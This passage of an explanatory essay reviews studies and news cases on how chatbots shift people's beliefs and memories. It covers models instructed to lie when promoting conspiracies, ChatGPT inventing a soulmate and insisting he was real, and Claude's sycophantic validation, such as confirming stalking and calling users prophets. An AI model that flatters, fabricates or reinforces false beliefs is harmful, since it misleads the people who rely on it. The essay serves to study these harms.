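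In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 21% among people who heard the counterarguments and by 1% in the control group. About 27% of the first group ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the controls. The effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The conversations didn't significantly reduce belief among participants who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

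Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, called the study an important step forward but pointed out that most participants still believed their theory. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, he argues that the psychological needs behind such beliefs remain, and compares a conspiracy theory to junk food that leaves people hungry. But belief did not rebound within two months, as it should have if those needs quickly restored it. Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell slightly, so participants don't seem to have swapped one for another. However, the participants were paid volunteers in online surveys, who may be easier to persuade than committed activists.

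In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues later reported that the method also worked on some of the oldest conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested it on new ones, about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The conversations increased trust in the official explanation of Kirk's death but not of the attempt on Trump, perhaps because no clear official explanation existed yet when the researchers ran that experiment, and a chatbot can help less when the facts are still uncertain.

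The people in these experiments may have been weighing evidence more than deferring to the chatbot. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that the effect persisted when researchers disclosed that the AI was trying to persuade, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. In the 2024 study, even people with minimal trust in AI typically lowered their belief by about 10 points, though people with more trust lowered theirs further. The arguments seem to account for much of the effect, with trust adding to it.

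Being open to arguments protects people only if they can tell good arguments from bad ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The standard GPT-4o changed belief by similar amounts in both directions.

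One participant was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

Participants' impressions were a poor guide to which version was misleading them. They rated the version that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against them, with stronger arguments and about the same bias. In the first experiment, a fact-checking model judged 26.5% of the promoting version's main factual claims to be plainly false, compared with 11.8% for the other version.

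The truth did have some advantages. Arguing against a conspiracy theory shifted belief by 40 points or more in 16% of participants, compared with 7% when the model argued for one. Participants who were misled and then corrected ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, its ability to promote conspiracies fell by about two-thirds, while its ability to debunk them hardly changed. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards all depend on the developer or operator.

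### Estimating a chatbot's reliability

A user can't get the accuracy figure for these calculations from how expert a chatbot sounds. Magnus argues that chatbots learn to write like experts whether or not the content is right, so a user who treats fluency as accuracy will defer too much.

Testing a chatbot on a topic one already knows seems more promising, but a chatbot that does well on that topic may still do badly on others. Magnus asked ChatGPT about inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, and got fairly good answers. ChatGPT then went badly wrong on a closely related idea that appears in only a handful of papers. He was using a 2023 version. Newer models get more facts right, but they are still less accurate on obscure and recent ones. Judging whether an answer sounds plausible is more useful for spotting bad answers than for confirming good ones, because an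 answer that contradicts itself is suspect, but one that sounds sensible may still be invented.

Published accuracy rates help when the user's question resembles the ones in the test. For a private or local matter, the user can at least consider what evidence the chatbot could have had. For example, a chatbot might tell a user who reports seeing a fire last night that there wasn't one. The denial deserves real weight, even against an eyewitness, if the chatbot found a report from the fire service. If it didn't search, it has no evidence about what happened that night.

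## What people do when a chatbot contradicts them

To judge the chatbot's denial properly, the woman at the library would have to work out how much weight its answer deserves. Few users do this. To see what people do instead, psychologists have given volunteers chatbots that were secretly set to be wrong. When volunteers asked for an answer and got a wrong one, they followed it most of the time, and some gave up correct answers they had been almost certain of.

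### Wrong answers to reasoning puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026) report the best-known experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps judging the result. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants completed 9,593 trials, each an attempt at one puzzle.

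The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test family, and each has a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each participant got seven puzzles, usually with a chat window where they could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others, with a short explanation each time.

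In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 worked alone. The people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access to the chatbot raised scores by about 25 percentage points or lowered them by about 14, even though people opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles.

Two figures are cited for how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers, 80% and 73%. Both count only trials in which the participant opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong. The higher figure, 79.8%, comes from the first experiment. The lower one, 73.2%, pools all three experiments, including a group that had extra reasons to be careful: Shaw and Nave paid them for correct answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. In the remaining pooled trials, participants rejected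 the chatbot's answer and either solved the puzzle (19.7% of all pooled trials) or still got it wrong (7.1%).

Neither figure is a share of people or of all puzzles. In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, so they followed it on about 42% of all such puzzles.

The figures also don't measure how often the chatbot changed people's minds, because participants didn't record an answer before opening the chat. The chatbot's wrong answer was the intuitive one, so it confirmed the mistake of anyone who had already thought of 10 cents and wrongly contradicted anyone who had worked out 5 cents. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm, because it leaves out mistakes that people would have made anyway.

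Having the chatbot also made people more confident. Average confidence was 77.0% with it and 65.3% without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, and the ratings were about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

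People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. People who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were better at resisting them. So were people who said they enjoyed demanding thinking, though less consistently. These are all correlations. People also answered the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot could have influenced their answers.

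Some participants avoided the problem by hardly using the chatbot. In the second experiment, people who opened it at most once scored about the same as people without it, whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong.

That experiment also gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. But people followed wrong advice about equally often with the limit (72.3%) and without it (74.6%). The limit seems to have hurt people's own reasoning more than it made them defer to the chatbot.

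In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the correct ones, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. The next table gives the share of puzzles each group solved.

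| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The bonus and feedback also helped people when they worked without the chatbot. As a result, a wrong chatbot still lowered the rewarded group's scores by about 19 points, compared with about 12 for the control group. The scores without a chatbot are less precise because each person did only one puzzle that way. The rewarded group made fewer mistakes overall, but there is no sign that a wrong chatbot lowered their scores by less. Because the payment and feedback came together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

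These puzzles are designed to mislead intuition, so they are unusually easy to get wrong. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw calls the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI.

### Giving up a correct answer

To measure changes of mind, researchers need to know what people believed beforehand. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to answer 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and to rate their confidence in each answer. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI. The researchers had told the AI to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer to each question, and had allowed it to lie.

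The third of their four experiments comes closest to testing a false denial. For the last of five discussions, the researchers gave each of the 420 students the question that student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 argued for the wrong answer, and 42% of the students switched to that answer after the conversation. Among students who instead only saw a message stating that the wrong answer was correct, 17% switched. Judging by the students' stated confidence, only about 3% should have switched by chance.

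Whether the students switched also depended on the AI's record. In a student's four earlier discussions, the AI had either always argued for the correct answer or always argued for the wrong one. Some students saw the correct answer after each discussion, and others never did. The table shows how many students abandoned their correct answer in the final conversation.

| | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
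|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

Students learned to distrust an unreliable AI when they got feedback. Those who got none followed the AI at least as often when it had been wrong every time as when it had not (the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). In everyday use, people often get no feedback, or get it long after the conversation. For example, the man with the email may never learn whether his colleague read his messages.

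The 67% figure also raises a concern about accurate chatbots. Students who had watched the AI get four answers right were the most likely to believe its one false answer. Their trust was reasonable given the AI's record, but it made them more vulnerable to the error. A more accurate chatbot would make such errors less often, but users might also be less likely to catch them.

People accepted the AI's answer far more often when they were already unsure. The first two experiments ended with questions on which participants' average confidence was only 21% to 23%, and they accepted its answer 84% of the time. The students mostly trusted the AI from the start and don't seem to have built up trust gradually. They lost that trust only when they learned that the AI had been wrong, even though the instructions had warned them that it might be.

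In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. The first time an adviser disagreed with them, 83% of those with GPT-5 sided with it, compared with 50% of those with a human. Nobody told the participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI.

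This result doesn't show that people preferred the AI because it was an AI. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, and the human advisers were ordinary volunteers who often had to defend an answer they had rejected themselves. In the final discussions, humans won people over 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. A language model can easily invent a good argument for a wrong answer about physics, which an untrained person may struggle to do.

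These results all come from an AI that was instructed to talk people out of their beliefs. An ordinary chatbot that is wrong about a library fire has no such instructions, and it may back down when the woman objects. The conversations were also short, averaging little more than a minute in the first experiment, and the students had nothing to lose by switching.

An older experiment, reported by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues in 2024, used mistakes that the AI made by itself. Participants saw ChatGPT's fact-checks of political headlines. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but it also labelled some true ones false, and people who saw those labels believed the true headlines less. People believed false headlines more when ChatGPT's fact-checks expressed uncertainty about them, which counts against hedged wording as a remedy. Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not significantly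 help people tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by humans did.

That version of ChatGPT is now very old, and a current model with web search would probably mislabel fewer headlines. That would reduce the harm, but wouldn't make readers any better at noticing the remaining mistakes.

### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who doesn't know something can also decline to answer, which protects them from acting on a guess. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI offers an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

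The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered correctly, but every model the team checked failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The live model had sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored replies. The gap grew, with people declining 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

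The other three experiments added a financial incentive for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Percentages in the table are shares of all questions.

| How the AI's advice appeared | Payment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
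| On request, with confidence ratings | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, payment rule repeated | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, payment rule repeated | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Some people must have given the AI's wrong answer to questions they would have got right alone, because the share of correct answers fell by more than half when no money was involved. If the AI had only led people to guess at questions they would otherwise have skipped, that share would have stayed the same or risen slightly.

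Payment made people ask the AI less often and reject more of its answers. When the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question, payment also made people decline more often, but people with AI still declined far less often than people without it. Based on the averages in that experiment, a paid participant would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

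Participants gained as much for a right answer as they lost for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile whenever they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 37.7 for those without it. For someone that confident, answering was the sensible choice, and the mistake was being so confident.

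Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this collapse can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was usually wrong. That goes too far, because participants had no way of knowing how bad this AI was. Whether deferring was reasonable depends on what they had reason to believe, and many would have known chatbots to be good at answering questions about films. The experiments also don't show what happens when an AI is usually right, in which case answering more questions could leave people better informed.

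The experiment with automatic advice is probably the most relevant to everyday life, since search engines now place AI summaries above their results without users asking for them. Even people who hadn't chosen to consult the AI almost stopped saying they didn't know.

### Pressure from groups of people and machines

People sometimes say they agree with others when they privately don't. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, but participants went along with the group on 37% of trials, according to *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026). Some people conform because they think the group knows better, and others because they don't want to stand out.

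People seem to conform less to machines than to other people on simple visual tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba cite experiments in which people conformed less to robots and virtual characters than to humans, although robots had more influence on harder judgments, such as reading an emotion. In a 2018 experiment by Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues, adults judging the lengths of lines gave in to a group of people but not to a group of robots, while children did give in to the robots. However, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2018 study in which robots had almost as much influence as people.

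Venerina and colleagues then compared how other people and AI influence answers to moral questions. In Moscow, 165 participants considered 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some answered alone. Others joined a video call with six people working for the researchers and heard four of them answer first. The rest first heard a recorded synthetic voice presented as an AI, which gave either only a verdict or a verdict with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, the group or the supposed AI gave an answer that most people would reject.

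Participants gave one answer aloud and then wrote one on a private form. The two answers differed 56% of the time in the group with other people, compared with 2.6% for those who heard the AI's reasons and 0.8% for those who heard only its verdicts. One participant, who felt no pressure from the AI's opinion, explained, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

This comparison matters because reality substitution concerns what people believe. Someone who agrees with a crowd aloud and writes down the opposite has kept their own view. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the people who heard the AI's reasons changed their minds. They may be right, but matching spoken and written answers don't prove it, because the answers of someone who ignored the AI would also match.

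The paper measures influence by how far each answer was from a predicted answer, and treats a small distance as strong conformity. But it also says that the predictions came from people who had answered alone, in which case a small distance would mean that the AI or the group had little influence. On the paper's interpretation, an AI that gave reasons had about as much influence as the group on the call, and an AI without reasons had less. Readers can't rely on that result until the description of the measure is corrected.

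A user can also consult several chatbots, and their agreement may be persuasive even without social pressure. Tsuchiya and Baba tested this with 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Participants read short profiles and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000, would commit another crime within two years or would want to see a date again. They made a first prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs, then made a final prediction. Each AI was a small statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote explanations for its predictions.

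People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. If the advisers' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. But the advisers had all learned from the same past cases, so they probably shared some errors, and people don't always follow the majority.

When the advisers mostly agreed, participants relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. People found more human-like advisers more useful in some tasks, but average performance was no different.

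A single disagreement could therefore be valuable to someone checking a chatbot's claim, but several identical denials might feel like stronger evidence than they are.

### What people see and remember

Most of these experiments concern facts, puzzles or opinions. The woman at the library has a memory of what she saw, and there is much less research on whether an AI can change that kind of memory.

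*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the largest set of experiments on perception, with 1,401 participants. In one task, people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad. An AI that learns from people's slightly biased judgments can exaggerate the bias, and people who then interact with the AI become more biased. Glickman and Sharot found that interacting with the AI amplified people's biases significantly more than interacting with other people did. They attribute the difference both to the AI's exaggeration and to the way people regard AI. Participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

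This is evidence that an AI can shift perceptual judgments, but only when what people see is ambiguous. A person can reasonably be unsure whether a crowd of faces looks slightly sad. It is much easier to tell whether a building is on fire, though the darkness outside the library made it harder to tell which building it was.

The best-known evidence on memory comes from a 2024 study in which Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a robbery and then questioned most of them about it. Five of the questions were misleading. One implied that the robbers had come by car, when they had arrived on foot. Some participants answered in a written survey, some talked to a chatbot with a fixed script, and some talked to a chatbot running a language model. A control group was not asked the misleading questions.

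People who talked to the language model formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group and 1.7 times as many as people who took the survey. The model misled them in 36.4% of their responses. A week later, they had just as many false memories and were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own.

The researchers had told the language model to agree with people's answers and reinforce them, so someone who accepted the suggestion about the car would get confirmation and further detail. This resembles the case of the man with the email more than that of the woman at the library. The chatbot added something false to what people had seen, without denying any of it, and then agreed when they accepted the addition.

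In a later experiment, some of the same researchers had 180 people read an article and then either read a summary of it or discuss it with a chatbot. People formed false memories of the article when the summary contained false details, and they formed more when a chatbot included false details in the discussion. This supports the 2024 result with different material, but it isn't an independent replication, and both experiments used chatbots set up to mislead.

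No experiment described here tests the library case directly. Jones and colleagues contradicted confident people, but about puzzles. The robbery study involved a witnessed event, but the chatbot encouraged mistakes instead of denying the truth. A direct test would show people an event in plain view, record what they remembered and then have a chatbot deny it. It would also need to let them check, because a user outside the laboratory can phone a friend or go back and look.

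### Why people give way

Earlier research suggested that people would resist advice more than this. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people typically move only about a third of the way towards advice from other people. Researchers have suggested several reasons why chatbots might sway people more, and have tested some more thoroughly than others.

One possible explanation is that accepting a chatbot's answer takes less effort than working one out. The payment experiments support this, since people who had something to gain asked the AI less often and rejected more of its mistakes. But saving effort can't explain why 42% of the students in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues gave up a correct answer, since they could have kept it without any further work.

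People may also think that the chatbot knows more than they do. This explanation has the best experimental support, because the same researchers varied the AI's record and found a large effect when students knew about it. The effect was similar when the AI stated an answer without arguing for it. With feedback, 25% of students followed such an answer from an AI that had been right four times, compared with 6% when it had been wrong. So people who have seen a chatbot be right before can trust it without feeling any rapport with it.

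The effect of confident wording is harder to assess because none of these experiments compared a confident and a hedged version of the same wrong answer. The bare message stated without hedging that an answer was correct, yet it persuaded far fewer people than a conversation did. Confidence alone therefore seems to have a limited effect on people who are already sure. It may matter more when people know little, as with the film questions, where a brief reply from the AI stopped nearly everyone from saying "I don't know".

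The evidence on fluency, meaning how easily a text reads, is weaker still. Shaw and Nave, and Marcoccia and colleagues, suggest that a fluent answer may prevent the doubt that would normally make people stop and think, but neither team tested this separately. In the students' experiment, conversations were more persuasive than bare messages, but they also contained arguments, lasted longer and responded to objections. To isolate fluency, researchers would have to keep the argument the same and change only how well it was written.

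The arguments themselves probably explain part of the difference. A plausible physics argument, even a wrong one, gives a student a reason to reconsider that a message without an argument doesn't. This also makes it hard to tell how much of the change was deference and how much was an honest attempt to weigh bad evidence.

Flattery may also help. Jones and colleagues examined what the advisers had written and found that flattering the participant was the strategy most closely associated with success, though this is only a correlation. Alnasser and colleagues found that ordinary chatbots also often combine flattery with contradiction.

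## How long conversations make the chatbot the only check on what is real

The volunteers in those experiments spent a few minutes with a chatbot, on questions somebody else had chosen. Micky Small, the screenwriter who waited on a beach for a soulmate, spent more than ten hours a day talking to ChatGPT about her own life in the spring of 2025. She doubted much of what it told her, but she usually took her doubts to ChatGPT.

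### A soulmate called Aven

Small had used ChatGPT almost daily for about a year and a half to plan her screenplays. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* draws on hundreds of pages of her chat logs. By her account, the trouble began in April 2025, when she asked ChatGPT how long they had been working on stories together. It answered a year and a half, then added that it thought they had been "building worlds" for much longer. Soon it was telling her that it had been with her through many lifetimes.

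Small first thought this was insane, but she believes in past lives and was curious. ChatGPT went on to tell her that she had been an Egyptian priestess and a French cabaret singer, and that in 1949 she had owned a feminist bookshop with a soulmate she had known in 87 earlier lives. It said the soulmate was alive again, as a Los Angeles writer called Aven, and that this time they would be together. ChatGPT may well have given her two different ages for herself, as OPB reports 42,000 years and CBS News reports at least 12,000.

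Small insists that she never asked for role play and never brought up the past lives herself. If so, her case differs from that of the man with the email, who raised the suspicion that his chatbot confirmed. ChatGPT made most of the claims in Small's case, though she already held a general belief that made them seem possible and strongly wanted them to be true. She later said that ChatGPT had reflected what she wanted to hear and also expanded on it.

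Nobody has established why ChatGPT started. That month, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could refer to all of a user's past conversations, and Small blames this change for her experience and those of many people she has since met. Many of her past conversations were about fiction, so one guess is that the model may have drawn on them and kept inventing, without any signal that the story was now about her. But OpenAI also withdrew an unusually flattering update the same month, and one person's transcripts can't separate the effects of the two changes.

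ChatGPT then made a prediction that Small could test. It told her Aven would be waiting just before sunset on 27 April, on a bench overlooking the sea at the Carpinteria Bluffs nature reserve. Small visited the spot beforehand and found no bench. ChatGPT told her it had got the location slightly wrong, and moved the meeting to a city beach a mile up the road.

Small also kept asking ChatGPT whether Aven was real. It replied that Aven existed "in a body" and brushed her teeth in the morning like anyone else. On the evening itself, Small stood by the lifeguard stand in a black dress and a velvet shawl and asked once more. ChatGPT said it was "absolutely sure". She gave up half an hour after sunset.

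Back in her car, Small asked ChatGPT what had happened. It had been writing as Solara, a name it had given itself, but it now replied in its ordinary manner that it was sorry if it had led her to expect a real event, because that wasn't true. Then it went back to writing as Solara and said that Aven hadn't been ready and that Small was exactly where she was supposed to be. Over the following weeks it promised a new meeting, at a Los Angeles bookshop at 3:14 p.m. on 24 May. Nobody came to that one either. When Small confronted ChatGPT, it answered, "I didn't just break your heart once. I led you there twice," and this time she didn't go back to believing it.

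### Asking a chatbot to vouch for itself

It is reasonable to ask a person "Are you sure?" because they may hesitate or admit that they exaggerated. ChatGPT could not find out whether Aven existed, so its "yes" was even weaker evidence than the sycophantic chatbot's agreement in the earlier calculation.

This check is circular, because the user asks the source they doubt to settle the doubt. Small did make a proper outside check when she looked for the bench, and it correctly showed that the description was false. But she took that result to ChatGPT, which explained it away as a small mistake about the location. It did the same with the empty beach. Asking a chatbot for reassurance adds nothing to what a user knows. Asking it to interpret contrary evidence is more harmful, because it can undo what the user has already learned.

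ChatGPT's apology in the car was true, but it left Small with two incompatible statements from the same source. Nothing in the conversation could show her which was right, so she believed the one she hoped was true. The later confession was also true, but it isn't much better evidence, because by then she was accusing ChatGPT, and it agreed with the accusation much as it had agreed with her hopes. It was the empty bookshop that gave her a reason to stop believing in Aven.

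Chad Nicholls, an Ohio man with a background in coding, asked ChatGPT for parenting advice, and the conversation moved on to his own childhood. ChatGPT told him that he was teaching it empathy by sharing his experiences, and that he had discovered a new way to train AI. He set out to use the discovery to build a free therapy chatbot. For months, his chatbot failed whenever he tested it, but whenever he asked ChatGPT whether the discovery was real, it said "absolutely", he told CBS News. He couldn't see why an AI would lie to him. Then he saw a television report about Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT had persuaded that he had invented a world-changing mathematical framework, and recognised his own situation.

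ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to warn government agencies about his discovery, then told him those agencies had him under surveillance. Someone who believes he is being watched has a reason to avoid outsiders who could correct him.

All three eventually stopped believing, which is partly why reporters could interview them. The founder of their support organisation, the Human Line Project, has heard from more than 400 people with similar stories. That number can't show how common the experience is, and people who still believe what a chatbot told them have no reason to get in touch.

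Stanford researchers examined 19 cases in an analysis released in April 2026. According to CBS News, the conversations spun out of control when a chatbot encouraged grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas and didn't push back as a person would have. Because the researchers were working from conversations that had gone badly, they could describe how such conversations develop, but not how many equally flattering ones cause no harm.

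### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contained

To estimate a rate, researchers need conversations that were not selected by outcome. Sharma and colleagues used a random sample from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user meant harm. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on four-level scales from "none" to "severe". Where it found moderate or severe potential for harm, it also checked for signs that the harm had happened. It then described what the user and the chatbot had done, software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The researchers worked from these summaries to protect users' privacy.

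On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept, which on its own would make the published rates slightly too low.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary gives rates of about 1 in 245 for the moderate level and about 1 in 60 for the mild level. Signs of a false belief appeared in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations, or 720. The team looked for these signs in moderate as well as severe conversations, so comparing 0.048% with 0.076% doesn't show that most severe conversations end in belief. There were about 7,200 moderate or severe conversations, so the signs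 appeared in roughly one in ten of them.

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. Rates also vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. For software development, which accounts for about 40% of Claude's use, the figure was below 1%.

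Flattering agreement was the most common way Claude distorted users' beliefs, followed by false precision, while outright fabrication was rare. The distortions were most often about what a third person thought or felt. In one group of conversations, users asked Claude to interpret another person's glances, emoji and timing of text messages, and Claude declared that the person loved them, sometimes giving a percentage. In another group, which would include the man with the email, users asked about colleagues, including whether they were being too paranoid about them, and Claude pronounced the colleagues toxic or manipulative.

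In severe conversations of 30 to 50 exchanges or more, Claude told some users that technical glitches and coincidences were proof of organised stalking, with verdicts such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". It told others that they were prophets or time travellers. Some of these users treated each reply as independent confirmation, and some cited other chatbots' answers as further evidence. Checking with a different company's chatbot can catch an invented fact, but it helps much less when both chatbots tend to agree with the user.

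The finding that validation is far more common than fabrication probably holds, though the method is biased towards it. A model rating a transcript can easily see gushing agreement, but it has to know the facts to recognise a plausible invention. It also can't tell whether a user's suspicion is true, and some users who called a spouse abusive were presumably right. But it can judge whether Claude had grounds for its certainty, and Claude usually didn't, because it had heard only one side.

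Conversations that distorted beliefs usually escalated, but those in which users asked for moral verdicts, such as who was right in a quarrel, mostly didn't. These users tended to come back for more verdicts. Testing a belief against reality was rare, and users' objections didn't always help, because in conversations about pseudoscience and health, Claude sometimes dropped its caution when the user pushed back.

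The team also looked for authority projection, in which a user treats the AI's judgement as above their own. The severe form, with statements like "I submit", appeared in only about 1 in 3,900 conversations. Users most often treated Claude as an expert or mentor, though some called it "Master". Authority projection and emotional attachment were the two factors most strongly associated with signs that users had adopted a distortion or acted on one. These are correlations, and one model made all the ratings from the same transcripts, so a statement like "you know better than me" could lead it to score both authority projection and belief highly.

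In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, for example after sending a message it had drafted. People often find out from the reply that a message was a mistake, but may simply feel better informed after adopting a false belief. The ratings don't show how the same people would have rated a franker answer, because users were never shown one.

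In that sample, the potential for distortion grew between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase was spread over months. It also appeared within subjects such as relationships, so a change in what people discuss can't fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or they may have sent fewer complaints about crude mistakes as the models improved, making personal conversations a larger share of the feedback. The team couldn't tell which explanation was right.

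All these figures describe one company's chatbot, as rated by that company's own models, and other chatbots may do better or worse. The study also treated each conversation separately. If Small had used Claude and spread her story over weeks of chats, the raters could not have connected a promise in one conversation with an excuse in another.

### How a shared delusion could build up

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the escalation. Psychiatrists use "folie à deux" for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. The paper proposes that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot, even if the chatbot doesn't believe anything.

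Most people prefer information that supports what they already think, and a sycophantic chatbot provides it. When a user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot's agreement makes them more certain, and they state it more strongly. The model generates its next reply from the conversation so far, including that stronger statement, so the reply tends to be stronger too. Meanwhile, the user may grow attached to the chatbot and see less of other people, who would sometimes have disagreed.

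To test part of this, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with a given degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot, with one of six personalities ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Over ten turns, each side's paranoia increased the other's.

The simulation is better evidence about chatbots than about people. It shows that a model's replies drift towards a paranoid user's messages, which is half of the loop. In the other half, a language model played the human, and some of the chatbots had instructions to be a bad influence. The paper acknowledges that simulated users reveal little about human thinking. Experiments with real people fill part of the gap. In some of them, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories within a single conversation. No experiment described here has followed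 the complete loop in real people over weeks.

Attachment may also matter less than the theory suggests. Dohnány and colleagues cite one study, on general knowledge, in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing it as conscious. A user can come to rely on a chatbot's word without falling in love with it or thinking it has feelings.

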